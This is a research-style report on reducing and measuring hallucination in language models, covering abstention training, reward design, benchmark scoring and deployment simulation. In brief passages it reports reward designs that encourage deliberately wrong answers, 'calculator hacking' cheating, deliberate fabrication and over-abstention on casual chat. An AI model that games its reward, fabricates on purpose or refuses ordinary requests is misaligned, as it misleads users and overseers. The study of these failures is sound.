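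Kang and colleagues argue that a model struggles to learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions, so it learns whatever response does best across all of them. If the training answers are dates, it learns to give a plausible date, and if they are "I don't know", it learns to say that. The model then gives the same kind of response to other unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same collections as the training questions, so they did not test whether a model trained to abstain would also do so on a new subject.

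### Training on more and less factual answers

A simple "I don't know" is a poor target for a biography when the model knows half the facts. Preference training avoids the need to write a better target. Katherine Tian and colleagues applied it to factual accuracy in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a version with these steps as a baseline for their own method:

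1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. Another model splits each answer into claims and checks them against web pages.
3. The researchers pair the two answers that differ most in their share of correct claims, provided that their lengths differ by less than 10%.
4. Training makes the more factual answer likelier and the less factual one less likely.

The last step, called direct preference optimisation, uses the same formula as a reward model but needs no separate model to produce the scores. The score of an answer is

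*r* = β × ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model),

where β is a constant that the researchers choose. If training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, their scores differ by β × ln 4, or about 1.4β.

The better answer in each pair may still contain false claims. All the answers come from the original model, so they become less representative of the model's errors as training changes it.

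### Rewarding facts and abstentions

Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on old answers in this way, because the model keeps writing new ones as training changes it. Whether it learns to guess or abstain when unsure depends on the reward for abstaining. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, but increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

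For long answers, researchers trained reward models to estimate how factual a text was. A reward model trained on text from GPT-3.5 overrated unfamiliar claims, but one trained on Llama 2's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, did not. Using the second reward model raised the share of true facts from 53% to 64% in biographies and from 54% to 80% in summaries of films and books. A company that trains a reward model on expert-written corrections could run into the same problem, because those corrections contain many true facts that are unfamiliar to the model.

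Rewards for stating accurate confidence have a different weakness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a badly designed reward can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model states confidence *c* and loses (1 − *c*)² points if it is right and *c*² if it is wrong. If it has a 70% chance of being right, its best option is to state 70%, which loses 0.21 points on average. But it loses almost nothing if it gives an answer it knows is false and states a confidence near zero. Adding 1 point for every correct answer removes this incentive, because the honest attempt then scores 0.49 points on average.

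### A yes-or-no reward checked against documents

Chen and colleagues tested a simpler reward on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, kept those that called for checkable facts, and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, a larger model compared every answer with the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

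An abstention contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer. With this reward alone, the model would do best to abstain every time, since an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns only 0.9 on average. A penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevents this. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

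They compared the method with fine-tuning on the most factual of eight answers, preference training, and two other rewards. One reward was a model's rating of general quality, and the other, VeriScore, was the share of claims that the documents supported. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The short-question column shows wrong answers as a share of all questions, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

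| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference training | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General-quality reward | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

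The VeriScore reward did almost as well on long answers but made them less useful. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true statements that are trivial or off the subject, whereas extra true statements don't raise the yes-or-no reward. Results were similar for Qwen3-4B. The yes-or-no reward cut its false claims from 66.2% to 37.7% and its wrong short answers from 68.7% to 41.9%, while its average on the ability tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

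Chen and colleagues stopped training if scores on any of the ability tests, which cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming, fell by more than 10%. The tests were therefore not held-out sets, and the lack of damage to these abilities is partly a result of the stopping rule.

The average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Almost all of the dropped claims were false, as the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

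The downside was greater for short questions. The table covers PopQA, a set of factual questions about particular people, places and works, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some figures are calculated from the published ones.

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
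| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 77.7% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 39.1% |

On PopQA, the share of questions answered wrongly fell by 62%, but the error rate among attempted answers fell by only 23%. If the original model had abstained on 55.2% of the questions at random, its wrong answers would have dropped to 34.8%, which accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. But it would have answered only 10.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 18.0% for the trained model. The trained model therefore chose when to abstain much better than chance, but most of the answers it gave were wrong.

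The training did not erase knowledge. When Chen and colleagues told the trained model to answer every PopQA question, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before the training.

These tests differ from the training prompts, but WildChat users ask about almost everything, so the study doesn't isolate transfer to a new subject.

### From biographies to films and medicine

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests transfer more directly, using three subjects: biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. It tests three open models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma.

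For each subject, a model wrote ten descriptions of every person, work or term in the training set. The researchers split the descriptions into claims and filtered some out. One filter kept claims that matched Wikipedia. Another used a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as it processes a claim to predict whether the claim is true. A second model then joined the remaining claims into a new text. If no claims remained, the researchers substituted a refusal. They then fine-tuned the original model on these texts.

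Training on short texts can make a model's answers shorter, and shorter answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors. The researchers therefore held the number of claims equal across the filters and added a control that kept claims at random. The table gives the results for Mistral on biographies of people outside the training set.

| Training texts | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
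|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia introductions | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own claims, random filter | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own claims, Wikipedia filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own claims, probe filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The random filter alone produced about half of the best method's improvement. For Mistral, it produced about two-thirds of the improvement on plots and a fifth on medical terms. The gain therefore cannot all be credited to better judgement about facts. The probe still added 23 points on biographies, and it did better than checking against Wikipedia even though its training texts contained more false claims. It probably did better because it selected claims that were familiar to the model.

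The loss of supported claims was much greater than in Chen and colleagues' biographies. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 18 supported and 44 unsupported claims per request before training, and 6 supported and 2 unsupported after training with the probe. Part of the loss comes from the short training texts, which the researchers needed for a fair comparison.

They then tested each model on the subjects it had not trained on. The table gives the share of supported claims with the probe filter applied.

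| Model and test subject | No training | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% | 56.8% |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 54.1% |
| Mistral, medical terms | 34.6% | 53.6% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6% | 65.9% | 55.2% | 49.2% |
| Llama 2, plots | 47.4% | 53.2% | 59.2% | 46.4% |
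| Llama 2, medical terms | 33.2% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 65.1% |

Training on the test subject worked best in every case. Training on another subject helped in 11 of the 12 cases, typically by about half as much. The exception was Llama 2 trained on medical terms, which did slightly worse on plots than the untrained model.

The researchers did not run the random filter across subjects, so shorter answers could explain some of the transfer. Shorter answers probably don't explain all of it, because in the same 11 cases, the model trained on a different subject also beat the random-filter model trained on the test subject.

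Refusals carried over much less predictably. After training on biographies, Mistral refused 29.3% of requests for biographies, 2.5% of requests for plots and none for medical terms. Training on plots instead raised its refusal rate for biographies to 44.5%. A company that trained a model on reports about engineers could find that it made fewer false claims about medicines but almost never declined to answer questions about unfamiliar ones.

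### Rare facts

More recent methods adjust the reward to the model's confidence. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises confident errors more heavily than hesitant ones, and rewards abstaining more when the model's other attempts at the same question were mostly wrong. The paper compares this method with R-Tuning and with TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Every model received five Wikipedia passages per question. Averaged over three tests, Llama 3 8B was right on 68.7% of the questions it answered with CalibraRL, 64.6% with TruthRL and 62.9% with R-Tuning. But CalibraRL and TruthRL both scored about 21.8 on the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, while R-Tuning scored 14.5.

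They also trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on two other sets. On that last measure, the model scored 9.7 on questions from Google searches and −1.4 on questions that require combining several documents. The −1.4 is still better than the −11.6 of a model that was only told to abstain when unsure. Training directly on the two test sets gave 14.4 and 5.1, so most of the gain carried over. But these models had passages to read, which makes it easier to tell whether an answer is supported.

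In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) studied models without that help on most of their tests. They trained a model to follow a target in the prompt, such as being right on at least 90% of the questions it answers, using the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. An earlier attempt had failed because of how the usual training procedure adjusts rewards. It takes several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right, a 50% target gives right answers 1 and wrong answers −1, which the procedure leaves unchanged. A 90% target gives them 1 and −9, but the procedure turns these into 1 and −1 as well, so the model can't learn to behave differently under the two targets. The new method leaves out the division.

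The training data was 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the table shows how far the accuracy of attempted answers fell short of the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%.

| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training with targets |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |
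| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 10.8 points | 7.2 points |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 26.5 points | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 37.2 points | 36.8 points |

A model that got every attempted answer wrong would fall short by 45 points, so 36.8 is close to the worst possible result. After training, the model abstained more on SimpleQA Verified, which improved its overall score. But the answers it still gave were about as unreliable as before, as they would be if it had skipped questions at random. This is a serious problem for reports like the one about Tveit, because her birthday is the kind of fact SimpleQA Verified tests. Larger models might separate known from unknown facts better. The 30-billion-parameter model answered only about 8% of these questions correctly when it had to answer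 them all, so it had few correct answers to single out.

### Questions with missing information

Abstention transfers more easily when the question itself shows that it has no answer. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained small reasoning models on a single problem that asked for the cost of a payphone call but left out the initial price per minute. They compared each model's answers with those of a copy instructed to abstain from unanswerable questions, and trained the model to behave like the copy without the instruction.

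After ten training steps on a problem with a missing price, Qwen3-4B handled 86.1% of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 47.0%, on a test that also included history and graduate science. Its success on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it wrongly abstained on 3.2% of them, up from none. The improvement disappeared when Li and Gu restored the price. Two other problems they tried gave almost no benefit.

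One example could have such a large effect because the model often detected the gap already. It would write in its reasoning that the price was missing, then assume one and carry on, so training only had to change what it did next. A question about Tveit's birthday contains no such clue, because nothing is missing from the question even if the model hasn't learned the answer.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on mathematics, using prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, the most cautious prompt cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct ones by only 3.1 percentage points. They then tested the model on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 question sets in subjects including history, medicine and geography, with many questions that are impossible to answer as posed.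 They scored it on F1, which combines the share of its abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions it caught. More cautious prompts raised this score from 0.472 to 0.677, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary chat model of the same size.

The effect of the prompts carried over from mathematics to other subjects. The score is less impressive, because about 45% of the test questions were unanswerable, and a model that abstained on every question would score about 0.62.

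### Holding back too often

A general tendency to abstain can also appear where it isn't wanted. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used question-answering tests to find a direction in models' internal activity associated with abstaining, then strengthened it. Abstention rose to 88–98% on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, where it was appropriate, but it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on friendly conversation openers. One model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no earlier conversation. The researchers altered the models' activity directly instead of training them, so training may not cause as much unwanted abstention. Even so, a company should include small talk and easy questions in its tests.

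Further training can also make a model less likely to abstain when unsure. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can erode abstention, and *PhantomBench* (2026) cites evidence that training models to reason does so. A company that trains its model to abstain and later trains it to solve harder problems should rerun its abstention tests afterwards.

Abstention training on the 1,000 reports about engineers will most likely also reduce the model's false claims about chemists and footballers, with perhaps half the benefit it shows on engineers. Part of that benefit will come from the model saying less. On obscure dates, it may abstain more often without getting better at recognising which ones it knows, and it will withhold some correct answers along with the false ones. It could lose as few as 0.2 correct claims per biography, as in Chen and colleagues'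 experiment, or as many as two-thirds of all supported claims, as in Mistral's biographies.

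## Do improvements on reported failures appear on independent tests?

Outside researchers can't retrain a commercial chatbot to see why it improved, but they can give each new version a test that its developer didn't build. If the improvement on past hallucinations generalises, the new version should also invent fewer facts on that test.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5's improvement on reported failures did not seem to appear on an independent test. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), a report from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked the model first overall but gave it a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In an online discussion of the result, a commenter writing as a member of OpenAI's staff said that GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 had each done substantially better than the last on an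 internal test made up of ChatGPT prompts that had previously led models to hallucinate. The commenter gave no figures, but offered several reasons for the poor independent score and acknowledged that Anthropic had done better.

### What a hallucination rate of 86% means

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that produced the score. It had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

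Models have no web search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

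This formula excludes correct answers. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, and its 86% rate applies only to the other 43%, so it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The table combines the hallucination rates with net scores from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page of April 2026. The other figures are calculated from those rates and scores, except for GPT-5.5's share of correct answers.

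| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 | 30% |

GPT-5.5 was worse than its rivals on every measure of error, but on the measure in the last column the gap was 10 points rather than 50. The hallucination rate exaggerates differences between models with different accuracy. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25, its rate is 25 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 50%. If it then answers 20 of the skipped questions correctly, it still gets 25 wrong, but its rate rises to 25 out of 30, or 83%.

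GPT-5.5 also improved on the outside test. Its net score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, so GPT-5.4 had scored about 6. Artificial Analysis attributed most of the gain to greater knowledge and reported only a modest improvement in hallucination, so GPT-5.4's hallucination rate must have been between 86% and 100%. At those rates, GPT-5.4 answered 43% to 47% of the questions wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5, a relative fall of 15% to 21%. The commenter was comparing GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's older models, while the criticism was about how it compared with its rivals, so both could be right.

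### Possible reasons for the gap

The commenter pointed out that AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. Search would probably lower GPT-5.5's error rate a good deal. But Artificial Analysis tested the rival models without search too, so the lack of search doesn't explain why they did better. Search could explain a difference between OpenAI's internal results and the outside ones only if OpenAI allowed it on the internal test, and the commenter didn't say whether it did.

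A second defence was that the test gives no credit for hedging. If a model replies "I think it was 1871, but I'm not sure" and the date is wrong, the grader marks the answer incorrect, although a hedged answer is less likely to mislead than a confident one. This would explain the gap between companies only if GPT-5.5 hedges its wrong answers more often than Gemini and Claude do. Artificial Analysis could check this by having the grader record hedges separately. However, the test's instructions tell models not to answer unless they are confident, which weakens the defence.

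The commenter also said that models that ask clarifying questions do better on the test, even if they would hallucinate after getting a reply. The grading does allow this, because it counts a request for more context as not attempted. But the effect is probably small, because Jackson and colleagues tried to remove any need for such requests. For example, they changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020.

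The type of question is a better explanation. OpenAI's internal test uses prompts from ChatGPT, many of which presumably call for long answers on familiar subjects, whereas AA-Omniscience asks for single facts that only an expert would know. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much this can matter. It reports results for the same models on prompts representing ordinary ChatGPT use, with browsing allowed, and on SimpleQA, without web access.

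| Measure | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, ChatGPT prompts | 26% lower | 65% lower |
| Answers with a major error, ChatGPT prompts | 44% lower | 78% lower |
| Wrong answers, SimpleQA | 10% lower (52% to 47%) | 13% lower (46% to 40%) |

Browsing doesn't account for the whole difference. On two public collections of prompts that ask for long factual answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not it could browse. A model can evidently become much more reliable in long answers while improving only slightly on obscure facts. None of these prompts came from user flags, so a gap between the two kinds of improvement can appear even when the test prompts aren't selected from reported failures.

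Hallucination rates on SimpleQA also depend heavily on the definition used. OpenAI reports a rate of 40% for gpt-5-thinking, which is the share of all questions it answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis' definition counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions that the model answered wrongly or didn't answer. Those made up 45% of the total, so the same answers give a rate of 89%.

Selection may still have inflated the gains on OpenAI's internal test, because the test consists of prompts that older models got wrong. OpenAI could measure this bias by collecting prompts that GPT-5.5 gets wrong and giving them to GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 did much better on them than GPT-5.5, much of the reported gains would be due to selection.

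### Scores in November 2026

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, but only because the questions changed.

The top scores have nevertheless risen steeply. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In April 2026, the highest score was 33. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the harder version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The lowest hallucination rate was 17% in April, for a version of Grok, and 4% in November, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-5.5 led on accuracy in April, but in November no OpenAI model was in the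 top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

The leaders on different measures behave differently. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong. By Artificial Analysis' definition, its hallucination rate is a little over half. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon had the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 4.2% is a share of the questions that Carbon didn't get right, not of all factual questions as Voss presents it, so Carbon answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. A user might prefer Fable if they check every answer, and Carbon if they can't.

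LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that rarely guesses, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Abstaining can also help a model's net score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth among the original 36.

These results are good evidence that models now make fewer false statements about specialist facts, but they also depend on how the questions were selected. Jackson and colleagues kept questions that were difficult for the models of 2025, which puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones. Removing the easy questions in 2026 put that year's models at a similar disadvantage. Because the method doesn't rely on the failures of a single company's models, comparisons between companies should be fairer than on a set built by one of them.

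Artificial Analysis also counts hallucination in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Of the two invented models from the discussion of scoring rules, the one that guesses on every question and gets 64% right would earn 6.4 points from this part of the index. The one that abstains when unsure and gets 60% right would earn 11. The index now penalises guessing, as Kalai and colleagues had argued the main rankings must before developers would stop rewarding it.

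### How hallucination tests age

A published test becomes less useful as models improve, its questions spread online and people find mistakes in its answers. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021, contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The researchers tested questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. A later model could beat GPT-3 on the filtered questions partly because it has different weaknesses. The unfiltered questions provide a check, since a gain that appears only on the filtered ones would point to an effect of how they were chosen.

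OpenAI selected for failures more directly when it built SimpleQA. In 2024 its question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and nearly all the writers had to find questions that at least one model got wrong. SimpleQA is therefore a collection of past failures, although people wrote the questions to cause them. It probably understates GPT-4's accuracy, and is fairer for testing other companies' models or comparing later models with each other, such as o3 and gpt-5-thinking.

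Google DeepMind researchers found wrong answers, repetitive questions and overrepresented topics in SimpleQA, and in 2025 published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. If 3% of them are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 40% will appear only slightly worse than it is, but one with a true rate of 2% will appear to make more than twice as many errors as it does.

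Tests of closed-domain hallucination, where the model must keep to a supplied text, have also become outdated. Vectara, a company that sells search software, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries include unsupported statements. The original documents were mostly short, and the best models' rates eventually fell below 1%. In late 2025 Vectara switched to a larger collection with longer documents from fields such as law and medicine. Voss gives rates from July 2026 of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for the newer GPT-5.4. Comparing these with the old rates would wrongly suggest that models had become worse at summarising.

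Keeping part of a test private makes contamination easier to detect. In FACTS Grounding, which Google introduced in December 2024, models answer from a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens. Google published 860 of the examples and kept 859 private. The headline score averages the two halves, so training on the public half would still inflate it, but the contamination would show up as a gap between the public and private scores. Before checking the facts, the graders reject answers that don't address the request, so a model can't score well with short, evasive replies.

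When Artificial Analysis launched the new version of AA-Omniscience, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, so there is no sign that the published questions gave models a general advantage. The comparison can't detect training on questions of the same style, because that would raise both scores equally.

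### Shorter answers and an unrelated fix

A fall in one measure of hallucination can hide other changes in a model's answers. In OpenAI's 2025 chart of ordinary ChatGPT use, gpt-5-main made fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o, but also fewer correct ones. If every claim was either correct or wrong, the average answer went from about 7.8 claims, with 1.0 wrong, to about 6.5 claims, with 0.6 wrong.

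The number of wrong claims per answer therefore fell by about 38%, while the error rate per claim fell by 26%. If gpt-5-main had made as many claims as GPT-4o at its own lower error rate, it would have made about 0.75 wrong claims per answer. By this estimate, two-thirds of the fall came from greater accuracy and the rest from making fewer claims.

Progress on one kind of reported failure is also weak evidence of progress on another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, meant to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI built new tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly.

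| Test | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health: acceptable replies | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance: acceptable replies | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 46% | 44% |
| SimpleQA: wrong answers | 49% | 52% |

Unacceptable replies fell by 90% on the mental health test and by 95% on the emotional reliance test. Both tests consist of difficult cases. More broadly, OpenAI estimated that poor replies fell by 65–80%. But the model made slightly more errors on SimpleQA.

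With more than 4,000 questions, a rise from 49% to 52% is probably larger than chance in the choice of questions would produce, but it is still small. OpenAI had reported 47% for gpt-5-main earlier in August, so scores for closely related versions of the model already differed by two points. The update was not meant to reduce hallucination, and its results don't show that fixing one fault causes another.

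### Graders that reproduce their training data

Hallucination tests of long answers usually need an automatic grader, because people can't check thousands of answers for every new model. In its GPT-5 tests, OpenAI used a model with web access to grade answers to the ChatGPT prompts. People who independently judged the claims it extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more factual errors than the people did. Even so, the measured hallucination rate could still be far off, because the grader and the people disagreed on 25% of claims and only about 10% of claims are wrong.

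Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, tested how well automatic detectors find hallucinations in unfamiliar material. They combined six collections in which people had marked the hallucinated words, giving 6,461 examples from tasks such as summarisation, translation and biography. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of marked words the detector found with the share of its flags that were correct.

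The fine-tuned detectors did well on the collections they had trained on and much worse elsewhere. The RAGTruth detector scored 0.835 on summaries from its own collection but 0.323 and 0.357 on summaries from two others. The PsiloQA detector, trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, flagged far too much when hallucinations were rare, scoring only 0.072 on answers drawn from a supplied passage. GPT-5-mini, which was given written instructions instead of fine-tuning, was rarely the best by a wide margin but was the most consistent across tasks.

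Huang and Lane traced these failures to the detectors' training data. Few words in RAGTruth's training summaries were hallucinated, and the detector predicted similarly low rates even for a collection in which people had marked almost half the words as hallucinated. A developer that used such a detector to grade its models could get a good score for a bad model. It could also miss a real improvement, because the detector would report a low rate for both the old model and the new one.

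The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. If a grader catches a share *s* of the wrong answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the right ones, it reports an error rate of

*s* × true error rate + *f* × (1 − true error rate).

If *s* is 60% and *f* is 5%, then when the true error rate halves from 20% to 10%, the reported rate falls by only about a third, from 16% to 10.5%. This assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for both models. If the grader misses a larger share of the new model's errors, the reported improvement can be too large.

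Vectara's ranking relies on HHEM, the company's own fine-tuned detector. Huang and Lane didn't test HHEM, but their results suggest that when Vectara changed its documents, its grader's accuracy may have changed too. OpenAI uses a general model with search, which avoids the narrowest kind of training data, but such models also have limits. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, inserted errors into factual passages and asked 14 models whether each passage contained a hallucination. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right about 84% of the time, but most scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would score 50%. Extra reasoning and web search helped only partly. Fine-tuning taught models to recognise particular patterns of error, but this didn't carry over reliably to new data.

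Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped with about 75% of the passages that people had marked in SHAM-Bench. When Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the passages GPT-5-mini missed, it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human labellers. No expert checked these classifications, so the 64% is approximate.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

A flagged set can't tell a company how often users will meet an error, because it leaves out all the conversations that nobody flagged. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the source of the random-sample results for GPT-5.6 Sol, addresses this problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

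1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before.
4. Grading models estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After the release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations and compares the results with its forecasts.

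Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", prompts from real use that had led earlier models to produce disallowed content. These prompts are therefore the closest published parallel to a flagged set. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance.

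The result covers only thirteen cases and concerns disallowed content, not false statements. But it is direct evidence for the critics' main concern, that a developer can see an improvement on past failures when users will see none, or the reverse.

The simulation also has weaknesses. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, though these included eight of the 11 where the rate changed a lot. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which OpenAI may be able to reduce. The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data.

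OpenAI used early versions of the method to estimate disallowed content from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it extended the published forecasts to categories closer to hallucination, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty. The simulation showed no significant fall in fabricated facts, although Sol repeated fewer of the errors users had flagged. OpenAI explained why it wasn't concerned about "the increases", which implies its estimate for fabricated facts had risen.

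This contrast doesn't prove that Sol improved only on flagged prompts, because the grader for fabricated facts is imprecise, which matters most when fabrications are rare. For example, if the grader catches 60% of fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of other replies, halving the true rate from 0.2% to 0.1% would lower the reported rate only from 1.12% to 1.06%, because nearly all the flags would be false alarms.

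The category is also narrower than hallucination. OpenAI's graders look for misaligned behaviour by examining the model's reasoning, so they are more likely to catch deliberate fabrication than an unintended error, such as a wrong date of birth for Johanne Tveit. OpenAI has therefore applied Deployment Simulation to one kind of false statement, but its forecasts for GPT-5.6 don't measure factual accuracy in general.

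OpenAI could produce one by scoring the replayed conversations with the grader from its GPT-5 tests, which checks each claim on the web. About 11.6% of gpt-5-main's answers to ordinary prompts contained a major error. OpenAI would need roughly 2,800 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth from that level, far fewer than the 1.3 million in the study.

Outside groups can't obtain OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of OpenAI's data, the forecasts were weaker but still informative. An independent tester could use the same public conversations to compare factual errors across companies' models, if it first checked whether the models had trained on them.
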